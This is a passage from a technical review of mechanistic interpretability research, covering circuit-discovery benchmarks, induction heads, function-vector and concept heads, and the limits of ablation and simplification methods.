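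Discovery methods do very well on such models. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) reports that ACDC, the search that cuts one connection at a time, perfectly recovered two compiled circuits with 10 and 15 connections. The search replaced each cut connection with zeros. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that a different method achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on four compiled tasks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen part of the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen part outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

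These tests are too easy to distinguish good methods from mediocre ones. Most of the weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream. Setting an unused component to zero changes nothing, since it already writes zero. A compiled model also performs only one task, so, as the sparse autoencoder paper points out, there are no prompts on which the circuit is switched off. Researchers therefore can't check whether a method can separate the task's own components from ones that the model needs for everything.

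Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models less tidy by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, but the components that do nothing remain in the compressed model.

### Transformers trained to contain a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, start from a compiled model but use it only as a teacher. They train a new transformer, with up to four heads per layer, to perform the same steps. Each head in the compiled model gets a randomly chosen counterpart in the same layer of the new one, and the remaining heads should contribute nothing. Training repeats three steps:

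1. Run the new model normally and penalise wrong outputs.
2. Pick a component of the compiled model and its counterpart in the new one. Replace both with their values on another input, and penalise any difference between the two models' outputs.
3. Pick a component of the new model that has no counterpart, replace it with its value on another input, and penalise any change from the right output.

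An earlier training method used only the first two steps. Gupta and colleagues found that with this method the intended components responded correctly, but components outside the intended circuit still substantially affected the output. They added the third step and trained their 16 main models until they scored 100% on every test on separate validation data. The resulting weights look much more like an ordinarily trained model's than a compiled model's do. On one task, their KL divergence (a measure of difference) from an ordinarily trained model's weights was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled model.

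The full benchmark contains 86 models, including one with a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

#### The answer key depends on the ablation

Because the circuits are known, the benchmark can also test ablation methods. The table shows how often replacing a single component changed the output in two of the models. One labels tokens as spam, and the other computes the fraction of opening brackets minus the fraction of closing ones.

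| Model and component | Value from another input | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, median component in the circuit | 100% | 22% | 0% |
| Spam, most influential component outside it | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Brackets, median component in the circuit | 86% | 67% | 93% |
| Brackets, most influential component outside it | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the spam model, zero ablation picks out only components outside the circuit. This can happen because the third training step stops an outside component from passing on information about the input, but still lets it write a constant that later layers rely on. Gupta and colleagues add that the circuits may not be entirely true, although they note that researchers already consider zero ablation unreliable.

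A true circuit can also fail a faithfulness test. Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of everything outside each known circuit with their means. On the 14 classification tasks, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100%. For the model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, accuracy fell to 0% when an answer had to be within 0.05 of the original model's answer, though 84% of answers were within 0.25.

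One likely reason is that training replaced outside components one at a time, so the models were never trained with all of them changed together. For most of the models added later, Gupta and colleagues replaced a random half of the outside components at once, to make them less likely to act as backups for one another. A low faithfulness score is therefore weaker evidence against a circuit in a language model than it seems.

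#### How much of the circuit the methods find

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, tested discovery methods on 16 models of this kind. They also limited each method to a circuit with no more connections than the true one, then measured its precision (the share of its connections that are right) and its recall (the share of the true connections that it found). These are the medians:

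| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Attribution patching | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Learned gates on connections | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Learned gates on components | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

Even with an AUROC of 0.96, these methods miss about 40% of the circuit because true connections are rare. In a model with 262 connections, 15 of them in the circuit, this AUROC means that an average true connection ranks below 4% of the 247 connections outside the circuit, or about 10 of them. That is enough to push many true connections out of the top 15.

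Preserving the model's behaviour doesn't guarantee the right connections either. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, learned gates on connections reproduced the behaviour almost as well as ACDC did (0.952 against 0.956, where 1 would match the model). But when limited to the same number of connections as the true circuit, the gates found less than half of the true ones. In a language model, where the true connections aren't known, only the behavioural score would be available.

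The ranking of the methods is less settled than the table suggests. Gupta and colleagues found plain attribution patching clearly worse than all the other methods, and suspected that training the models to perfection had made their gradients very small. In the test by Tan and colleagues, plain attribution patching came close to the top. The two studies used different selections of models and different procedures for turning scores into circuits, and either difference could explain the change. Even within their own study, Tan and colleagues got a different order when they computed the AUROC from ten fixed circuit sizes instead of every possible threshold.

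The benchmark also has fewer independent tests than models. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of its models because their circuits matched those of eight others at the level of detail the benchmark uses for comparison.

Tan and colleagues used some of the remaining models, whose circuits are known, to train a graph neural network to recognise the circuit in a new model. The network reached a median AUROC of 0.946, but its recall was only 0.462 at the true circuit size. Extending this approach to language models would be hard, since they know of no established way to identify the true circuit with certainty in those models.

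#### What a failure on a small model rules out

Gupta and colleagues argue that their benchmark offers a worst-case check, because a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny model with one task won't be reliable in a large model with thousands. The check also takes little compute, since each of their models trained in about one to eight hours on a single graphics card. One model in which a method misses the true circuit is enough to refute the claim that the method always finds it. Nobody can dismiss that counterexample by disputing which circuit is the true one, at least if the components were tested in the way they were trained.

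Failure on a small model is strong evidence against the claim that a method works in general, but weaker evidence that the method will fail on a language model. If attribution patching failed because perfect training left tiny gradients, the test bed caused the failure, and the method might do better on a language model. Success on a small model is even less likely to carry over. In the benchmark's IOI model, replacing any one circuit component changed the answer at least 48% of the time. In GPT-2 small, Gupta and colleagues found that replacing a component changed the answer an average of 2.8% of the time for components in the IOI circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, leaving out the first MLP. Some components outside the circuit also had more effect than some inside it, so a method would have a much weaker signal to work with.

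### The textbook induction circuit in a two-layer model

An ordinary small model has no answer key, but it is simple enough for researchers to test a proposed mechanism piece by piece. One team did this for induction in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs, using a method called causal scrubbing:

1. Write down which information each part of the mechanism is supposed to use.
2. Replace everything else with its value on another, randomly chosen text.
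3. Measure how much of the mechanism's benefit remains.

Two heads in the second layer, 1.5 and 1.6, looked like induction heads. On tokens after which induction tends to help, the model's average loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the team replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on other text. The difference of 0.053 is the benefit that a good explanation should preserve.

In the textbook account, an induction head's queries and values come from the token embeddings, and its keys come from the previous-token head. The team tested this, then refined it:

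| Information that the induction heads keep | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the textbook account allows | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also what other first-layer heads add through their usual attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, with queries that treat three first-layer heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

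The textbook account preserves about a third of the benefit, although each of its parts preserves at least half. In every row, the result for all three parts together is close to the product of their separate results. For the textbook account, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. If errors generally compound like this, an explanation with three parts that are each 90% right would preserve only about 73% of the effect.

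The team described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the original induction-head paper and asked them to guess the result, and their guesses were close to the low figure for the textbook account. Part of the shortfall may come from spoofing, since the test mixes activations from two texts.

The last refinement deals with heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. For example, from the last "Democratic" in one text, head 0.2 attended to every occurrence of "Democratic". This made its attention pattern vary from text to text, but every copy of a token has the same embedding in the first layer of this model, so the head's output was the same as if it had attended only to the current token. The team could therefore replace the pattern with a much simpler one and lose little.

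### Circuits that belong to the toy task

Researchers have also trained small models on tasks reduced to their basic pattern. Such a model may learn a solution that would be useless or impossible in a language model.

#### The IOI task with two heads

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny transformers on sequences such as "John Mary Mary", followed by a separator. The model has to answer with the name that occurred only once. A one-layer model with one head gave each name a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it solved the task perfectly.

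One head attends about equally to the first two names and promotes both. The other writes mainly in the direction of the right name minus the wrong one. Adding the outputs cancels the wrong name:

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

Adhikari's attention maps show the contrasting head attending to the third name and to whichever of the first two differs from it. A head in a single layer can't make the comparison this pattern suggests, because its query always comes from the separator and each key depends only on the name and position it encodes. If the first two names are fixed, the ratio of the head's attention to their positions must stay the same whatever the third name is.

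An average over many sequences can nevertheless look like a comparison. Suppose a head's attention score is 3 points higher for Mary than for John, and 1 point higher at the third position than at the others:

| | Unrepeated name | Repeated name, first time | Repeated name, third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary is unrepeated | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| John is unrepeated | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

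The head attends most to Mary in both cases, but the average makes it look as if it attends to whichever name is unrepeated. Looking at single sequences would easily show whether this explains Adhikari's maps.

Adhikari suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complicated than necessary because those models must learn many tasks at once. The tasks also differ, which could explain some of the gap between two heads and 26. With six names there are only 60 possible sequences, and each training batch contained all of them, so the model never received an unfamiliar one. The names also always occupy the same positions, so a model can solve the task by adding the first two names and subtracting the third, which wouldn't work in ordinary sentences. The result shows that two heads are enough for the bare pattern, but it isn't direct evidence about GPT-2 small.

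Even on the bare pattern, models can find more than one solution. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers and one head in each. It performed about as well as the one-layer model but relied on passing information between layers, which a one-layer model can't do. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's queries lowered accuracy by about 100 percentage points, removing it from the values by about 93, and removing it from the keys by about 27.

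#### Heads that rule out letters

Another researcher trained models with one or two layers on 24-letter sequences, each made of a block of six random letters repeated four times. One of the one-layer models was modified to mix each token's key with the previous token's, which makes induction possible in a single layer.

The models learned to suppress letters as well as copy them. In the modified one-layer model, two of the four heads attended to the last few letters and lowered their probability. The researcher called them anti-induction heads and suggested that they help because there are only six letters, so ruling out a few leaves a good chance of guessing right. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ruling out three or four would barely improve the guess. The models also learned never to repeat a letter immediately, which is wrong for blocks such as "AABBCC". The modified model and the two-layer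 model both had a loss of 2.31 on these blocks, compared with 1.24 and 1.40 respectively on ordinary test sequences.

The researcher interpreted the weights as showing that the modified model copied the letter five places back, which is always the right one with a block of six letters. On this reading, the trained model used a fixed distance instead of matching tokens. The two-layer model seemed to look for the earliest occurrence of the current letter and copy what followed.

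To test this reading, the researcher gave both models two different blocks, such as "XYZRST" and then "ABCDEF", repeated as units of 12 letters or continued with the second block only. The numbers below are the loss on the last 12 letters, so lower means that the model expected that continuation more:

| Continuation | Modified one-layer model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats both blocks | 0.99 | 0.73 |
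| Repeats only the second block | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Two models with similar losses on the training task therefore behaved very differently on new input, in the direction the analysis had predicted. This result supports the analysis, but it is also a reason for caution about the models, since a head found in one of them may reflect the small alphabet and fixed block length more than anything about language.

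### Bracket sequences and explanations that fail on new input

Sequences of correctly nested brackets, such as "([])[]", are a common test case because we know exactly how to complete them. To choose the next closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Mathematicians call the set of all such sequences a Dyck language.

A transformer can master this task without showing the rule in its attention patterns. Wen and colleagues (2023) support this with a theoretical argument and experiments with brackets of limited nesting depth in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. Working solutions can have very different attention patterns, and their individual components can lack any structure that reflects the task. Clear patterns sometimes emerge, but Wen and colleagues suggest that they may be infrequent. They conclude that examining components one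 at a time isn't sufficient for understanding a trained transformer.

This can happen, for example, when several positions have the same value. Attention can then move among them in any way without changing what the head writes, as it did with "Democratic" in the two-layer induction model. An attention map that looks random therefore doesn't prove that a head is inactive.

An explanation that looks right may hold only for the inputs used to check it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. As far as they could tell, the first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses this depth to attend to the correct opening bracket.

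They then simplified the second layer's attention, a common way to make a head easier to understand, and checked whether the model still made the same predictions. One simplification kept only the few dimensions in which the queries and keys vary most. With four dimensions, the simplified model agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified version often disagreed with it and so predicted failures that didn't occur.

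Another simplification put all of a position's attention on the token with the highest score. It agreed well with the original model on new structures but not on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original, which scored about 75%. So a simplification can match the original on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another.

Friedman and colleagues think that simplification tends to keep the strongest features and lose weaker ones that matter only in harder cases. For example, the main dimensions recorded whether the depth was odd or even, which narrows down the matching bracket but doesn't distinguish a depth of 10 from a depth of 12.

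They found the same problem in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one head at a time to 16 of its 64 dimensions caused little disagreement with the original model for most heads. Simplifying a head that behaved like an induction head caused the most disagreement, on words that had occurred earlier in the same function. Among characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified model agreed with it on 75% in Java and on as few as 61% in programming languages not seen in training.

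## Induction heads followed from two-layer models to large language models

Induction is probably the best-studied case of a head-level explanation developed in small models and later tested in large ones. In the two-layer account, an induction head uses information from a previous-token head to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared, and copies it. Olsson and colleagues proposed that heads like these account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning means using the text of a prompt to predict what comes next, without changing the model's weights. Their evidence came from 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and from more than 50,000 head ablations.

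### Loss late in a text and accuracy from examples

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. In few-shot tests, they put several solved examples in the prompt and score the model's answer to a new case. Olsson and colleagues instead compared how well a model predicts early and late tokens in ordinary text:

in-context learning score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, so a higher score means the text in between improved the model's predictions more.

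In models with at least two layers, the score jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during a short stretch of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 nats means the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the later position. Prefix-matching scores rose during the same stretch. The jump did not occur in one-layer models, which can't form induction heads.

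After the jump, the score barely changed, and it was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter model. The large models predict better at both positions, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens. Few-shot accuracy generally improves with model size, so the loss-based score can't be used as a measure of it.

The score can also rise when a model gets worse. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th. Removing a head that helps with ordinary prediction might raise these to 3.4 and 2.8, because the longer context makes up for some of the damage. The score would then rise from 0.4 to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most of the heads that were not induction heads raised the score, and they explain it this way.

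### How strong the original evidence was

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for two claims:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

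The strongest evidence came from ablation. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning score seemed to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues consider ablation a principled way to measure each head's share there, because only attention heads can use earlier tokens and their effects are nearly additive if the attention patterns stay fixed. MLPs complicate this, because an MLP might use the outputs of two heads but work almost as well with either one.

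"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" has no ablations for its full-scale models. The computation needed to remove every head in turn grows with the number of parameters to the power of about 4/3, so a model 1,000 times as large needs about 10,000 times as much.

A second experiment changed the architecture. Each head could mix the key at one position with the key from the position before:

new key at j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

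Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. Such keys make induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models with this change made the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that induction is the simplest way to get the improvement, but large models may have other ways.

For large models, the evidence was mainly that induction heads and the higher score appeared at the same time. Models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, and only a few were trained on other data. The full-scale models had only 14 or 15 saved checkpoints each, compared with 200 for the small ones, so the shape of their curves is less certain. Olsson and colleagues thought the most convincing alternative was that other heads that build on earlier heads form during the same part of training, and might matter more than induction heads in large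 models.

They also described individual heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. One head passed the test on random tokens, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85, and also helped to translate between English, French and German. It attended to the word to be translated next, even where the word order differed. Another helped to label lines of text by their pattern. At "January bird", for example, it attended mainly to "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, and not to "grey bird". On similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the right places. These heads can do more than literal copying, but a few examples can't show how much of a model's in-context learning depends on them.

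### Removing induction heads from larger models

Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova ran some of the missing ablations in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* and measured few-shot accuracy instead of loss. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

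Removing the top heads badly damaged the recognition of repeated letters, but induction heads might be expected to matter for that. Another set of tasks used pairs of words. From labelled examples, the model had to learn to distinguish, say, a fruit followed by an animal from a piece of furniture followed by a profession. For a query such as "mango shark", they left out examples such as "mango monkey", so that exact matches wouldn't help. The table gives the accuracy in percent:

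| Task and model | Intact | 1% removed, highest-scoring | 1% removed, random | 3% removed, highest-scoring | 3% removed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, 10 examples, Llama | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Two labels, 10 examples, InternLM2 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| Four labels, 20 examples, Llama | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| Four labels, 20 examples, InternLM2 | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

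The highest-scoring head in Llama-3-8B attended from the end of "grape" to words that had followed fruits in the examples. This suggests that the head matches categories as well as identical tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had proposed. Not every head or prompt showed such a clear pattern.

Crosbie and Shutova also used seven standard language tasks and measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the targeted 1% of heads cut this benefit by 63.8% on recognising subjective sentences, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On sentiment classification, it cut the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. On hate speech detection, the targeted removal was not clearly worse than the random one. These percentages can exaggerate a small change. If ten examples add only 4 points of accuracy, a loss of 5 points counts as 125%.

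In both models, removing the top heads generally hurt accuracy with ten examples more than accuracy with none. Removing random heads did not, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. But these were all classification tasks, and the examples included every label, so the right answer was always in the prompt. The results show that induction heads matter when the model can copy the label from a similar example, but leave open what happens when the answer has to come from somewhere else.

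Crosbie and Shutova add that they did not test whether other mechanisms matter too, and that removing one part of a model can't rule this out. They also cite a 2023 study in which Bansal and colleagues could remove up to 70% of the heads in the 66-billion-parameter model OPT-66B with little loss on a range of tasks. The heads that mattered overlapped only partly with those that had high prefix-matching scores.

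### Function-vector heads

Function-vector heads carry information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate, and so help determine what the model does with the next input. An induction head instead contributes a token from the prompt. Todd and colleagues found in 2024 that the output of function-vector heads on examples of antonyms can make a model produce antonyms in a new context.

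Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models. They concluded from ablations that function-vector heads are the main source of few-shot learning, especially in larger models.

This seems to contradict Crosbie and Shutova, but part of the difference may come from how each study chose its heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that few heads are both induction heads and function-vector heads, but that heads of each type tend to score fairly high on the measure for the other type. Removing heads by prefix-matching score alone can therefore also damage the model's information about the task. To separate these effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest function-vector scores that were not among the top 2% by induction score, and did the same in reverse. This leaves heads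 that score high on both measures out of both sets, so their effect is not attributed to either type.

They also found that some heads have high prefix-matching scores early in training and later become function-vector heads. A trained model might therefore need few induction heads for a task it could not have learned without them. Ablating heads in the trained model can't test whether learning the task depended on induction heads.

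### Training a model with less reason to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training two models of 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. One was trained normally. For the other, they left out of the loss any token that completed a pair already present in the context. In "fox lamp rain fox lamp", the second "lamp" is left out because "fox lamp" has occurred before, but the second "fox" is kept. The model still receives the excluded tokens, 31.7% of the data, as input, but it is not trained to predict them.

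They then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks in which the model has to produce an answer instead of extracting it from the input. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for example, it should answer "Cairo". In some tasks only a few answers are possible, so an example may happen to share the right one. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran each task again without such examples:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Copying discouraged |
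|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at copying random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever scored above 0.8 for prefix matching | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy on all 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Accuracy on all 34 tasks, no example with the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Accuracy on the three sentence-level tasks | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Accuracy on the three sentence-level tasks, no example with the right answer | 4.7% | 18.1% |

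Discouraging copying greatly reduced it. The smaller number of training tokens does not explain the drop, because accuracy at copying was still 93.5% when Şahin and colleagues excluded the same number of tokens at random. Yet the two models were about equally good at the 34 tasks overall, and both began to improve on them at similar points in training. This kind of few-shot learning therefore does not require the sharp rise in prefix matching.

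The sentence-level tasks help reconcile the earlier studies. The ordinary model did well on them only when an example could contain the right answer, so much of its accuracy probably came from copying. In the tests by Crosbie and Shutova, an example always contained the right label, which is when removing induction heads should do the most harm.

The table doesn't establish that discouraging copying makes a model better at producing new answers. When no example has the right answer, any answer copied from the examples is wrong, so a model that tends strongly to copy is at a disadvantage. A stricter version of the training also excluded tokens that resembled earlier ones, bringing the total excluded to 52.5% of the data. That model did better than the ordinary one on only 7 of the 24 tasks with a clear difference, but on 16 of 26 when no example had the right answer. The stricter rule may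 also have removed useful training signal unrelated to copying.

#### What the jump in the loss-based score reflects

The experiment also indicates that the jump Olsson and colleagues observed mostly reflects when a model learns to copy. The ordinary model's loss-based score made the usual jump, while the score of the model trained with less incentive to copy got worse during training. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only from tokens that induction can't predict, neither model's score jumped suddenly, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

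#### How far the result extends

Training didn't remove induction entirely. By the end, the second model's accuracy at copying random tokens was 66% below the ordinary model's, a smaller gap than after 5,000 steps. The experiment therefore can't show that few-shot learning is possible without any induction heads. Function-vector heads still formed in this model, and they remained important for the tasks.

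Some prefix matching may arise for reasons unrelated to copying. Models can use information about the previous token for other purposes, such as combining the pieces of a split word. Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This is still low, but the heads that responded were among the top five for prefix matching at the end of ordinary training.

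The main comparison uses one training run for each condition. Two more runs with different random seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. Both models were weak, averaging 4.3% and 6.1% accuracy on word translation, so few-shot abilities that appear only in more capable models might develop differently.

#### Which training data produce induction heads

Şahin and colleagues showed, by excluding different tokens, that induction heads form largely because pairs of tokens repeat in text. They cite other evidence that the training data matters. Wang and Murfet (2026) sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads in a model of 3 million parameters by weighting selected tokens differently. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) studied which statistical properties of the training text lead to induction heads. Chan and colleagues (2022) found that in-context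 learning emerges when a few items are very common and many are rare, as words are in natural language.

### Heads that copy whole words

Copying one token at a time works poorly for translation, where a word may have three tokens in one language and two in another. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues use the term "concept induction heads" for heads that copy whole words.

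Their search uses activation patching. The clean prompt contains random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The same random tokens then repeat, followed by "w". The corrupted prompt has different tokens in its first half, so there is nothing to copy. They copied a head's output at the position just before the second "w" from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measured whether the probability of "ax" rose one step later. A head that copies only the next token would make "w" more likely, so a head that also makes "ax" more likely is probably carrying the whole word.

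Heads could also pass this test by copying any sequence of several tokens. But when random tokens replaced the word, the largest effects were at most a third as big in all four models (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b). The heads that scored highest for words were mostly different from those that scored highest for single tokens.

Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of each group with averages while a model completed lists of ten words. In Llama-2-7b, the groups had different effects:

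| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | fails | little change |
| Copy English words | little change | little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | little change | large drop |

Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results. Pythia-6.9b's results were less clear when the token heads were removed. A model can copy English words by either route, so neither ablation impairs that copying much.

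When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads, the models began to paraphrase text they were supposed to repeat. Llama-2-7b changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a shorter equivalent expression. The researchers chose 32 because removing that many caused paraphrasing without stopping the copying altogether, so these examples illustrate the two routes but don't show how often models paraphrase.

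Patching also separated concept heads from function-vector heads. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads as Llama-2-7b translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them as it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then translated the Spanish word into Chinese. Patching function-vector heads changed the output language but not the word's meaning. The separation isn't complete, since in each of the two Llama models one head had both the highest concept score and the highest function-vector score.

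### Heads that choose between several continuations

A simple induction head has no way to choose between matches when a token has had several different successors. If a text has mentioned San Antonio and San Francisco, for example, the head finds two matches at a third "San". *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) studies how models solve this problem.

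The sequences consisted of a few random tokens arranged in fixed blocks. With the blocks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" in shuffled order, "c" is followed immediately by "a" in the second block and by "b" in the third, so the model has to work out which block it is in. Harder sequences arranged the blocks into larger repeating units. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the prompt alone.

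Saanum and colleagues identified induction heads with the usual test on repeated random tokens, then checked where these heads attended in the new sequences. They call some heads in later layers adaptive because these learned to attend to the successor from the right kind of block. Heads in earlier layers were static, attending to successors whatever the context. In the San Antonio example, the prompt ended by praising the city with the Alamo. An adaptive head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model attended more to "Antonio" than to the other name, while a static head attended about equally to both.

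Setting the output of all the induction heads to zero made the two smaller models fall to chance on these sequences. The largest model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads of other kinds had little effect. This is strong evidence that the models need induction heads for the task, though the usual caution about zero ablation applies. But the experiment removed adaptive and static heads together, so it doesn't measure how much the adaptive ones contribute.

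The adaptive heads seem to get some of the information they need about the context through previous-token heads. Head 13.4 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model attends from each token to the one before it. A probe could tell from its output, with more than 90% accuracy, whether a block was of the same type as the previous one. After Saanum and colleagues removed this head, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the right one. In the two-layer account, a previous-token head supplies only the identity of the previous token, and removing it should stop the induction head from finding successors. In the larger model, other heads may have supplied that identity while 13.4 passed on a longer history.

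### Which parts of the two-layer account hold

The copying behaviour and the test for it have held up best. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still uses the test from Olsson and colleagues, with a threshold of 0.3. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads on sequences of length 128. Models with a separate built-in component for copying had only 4, although they copied better. This drop is expected if the test finds the heads that do the copying, because the separate component took over that work.

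A head with a high prefix-matching score still may not copy. In the model that Şahin and colleagues trained with less reward for copying, six of the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the logit of the correct token, compared with two in the ordinary model. The usual test also gives high scores to both static and adaptive heads.

There is less evidence that large models use the same two-head mechanism. Crosbie and Shutova call the heads they studied behavioural induction heads because they didn't trace which earlier heads feed into them. The results on head 13.4 suggest that the basic arrangement is also present in a larger model but carries more information than the two-layer account allows.

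Whether induction heads produce most in-context learning depends on how that learning is measured. The claim remains plausible for the loss-based score, since the jump in that score largely disappears when training discourages copying. It is too broad for few-shot accuracy. Induction heads matter a great deal when the examples contain the answer, but function-vector and concept heads appear to matter more when the model has to produce an answer that isn't in them.

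## Whether heads found on one set of prompts hold for other prompts and models

Researchers name a head after what it does, such as moving names or selecting answers, on the prompts they chose. To use that name more widely, they need evidence that the head does the same thing on other text, and separate evidence that other models have heads like it.

### The same head on ordinary text

Luger and colleagues examined heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku with HeadVis, a tool that shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text. They measured induction with a prefix-matching score computed on naturally occurring repeats, and found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers mostly copied after exact repeats, while some in the middle layers also matched merely related words, such as translations, antonyms, or "aunt" and "uncle".

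In a poem, one such head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest contribution to its attention score came from a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, paired with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then promoted a line break, just as a literal induction head would copy the token it attends to, so only its QK circuit was unusual. The same head also did ordinary induction on a repeated "I'm", so a test with exact repeats might find it but would not show that it also matches rhymes.

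The line-width head also connects the halves of split words and the two tokens of a year. To check whether these three behaviours were different, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. They treat this only as a hint, since directions of high variation may have little effect on the attention score. If the clusters do reflect different behaviours, someone who ablated this head on line-breaking prompts, with arithmetic as the comparison task, could wrongly conclude that it serves only line breaking.

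The answer-selection head is a harder case. Earlier work found it on multiple-choice questions, but none of the ordinary text examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. In the examples that Luger and colleagues broke down, which included sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it. Different features were active in each example. Several of them were nearly unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together.

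Their best guess is that the head has one general role, and that answering multiple-choice questions is a small part of it. They are not fully convinced, because they have no description of the role precise enough to test against every example. This is a serious gap, since "relevant content" could describe almost anything a model copies.

A description of what a head does can also hold almost perfectly on a controlled test and still be incomplete. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, a head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. But some of the head's examples from ordinary text were not about places, and others contained places from a single region with no odd one out.

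These four heads come from one model and were selected as case studies, so they can't show how often a narrow name is wrong. The evidence comes mainly from attention patterns and feature breakdowns, which don't establish how much each behaviour affects the model's predictions.

### Heads selected on symbols and tested on sentences

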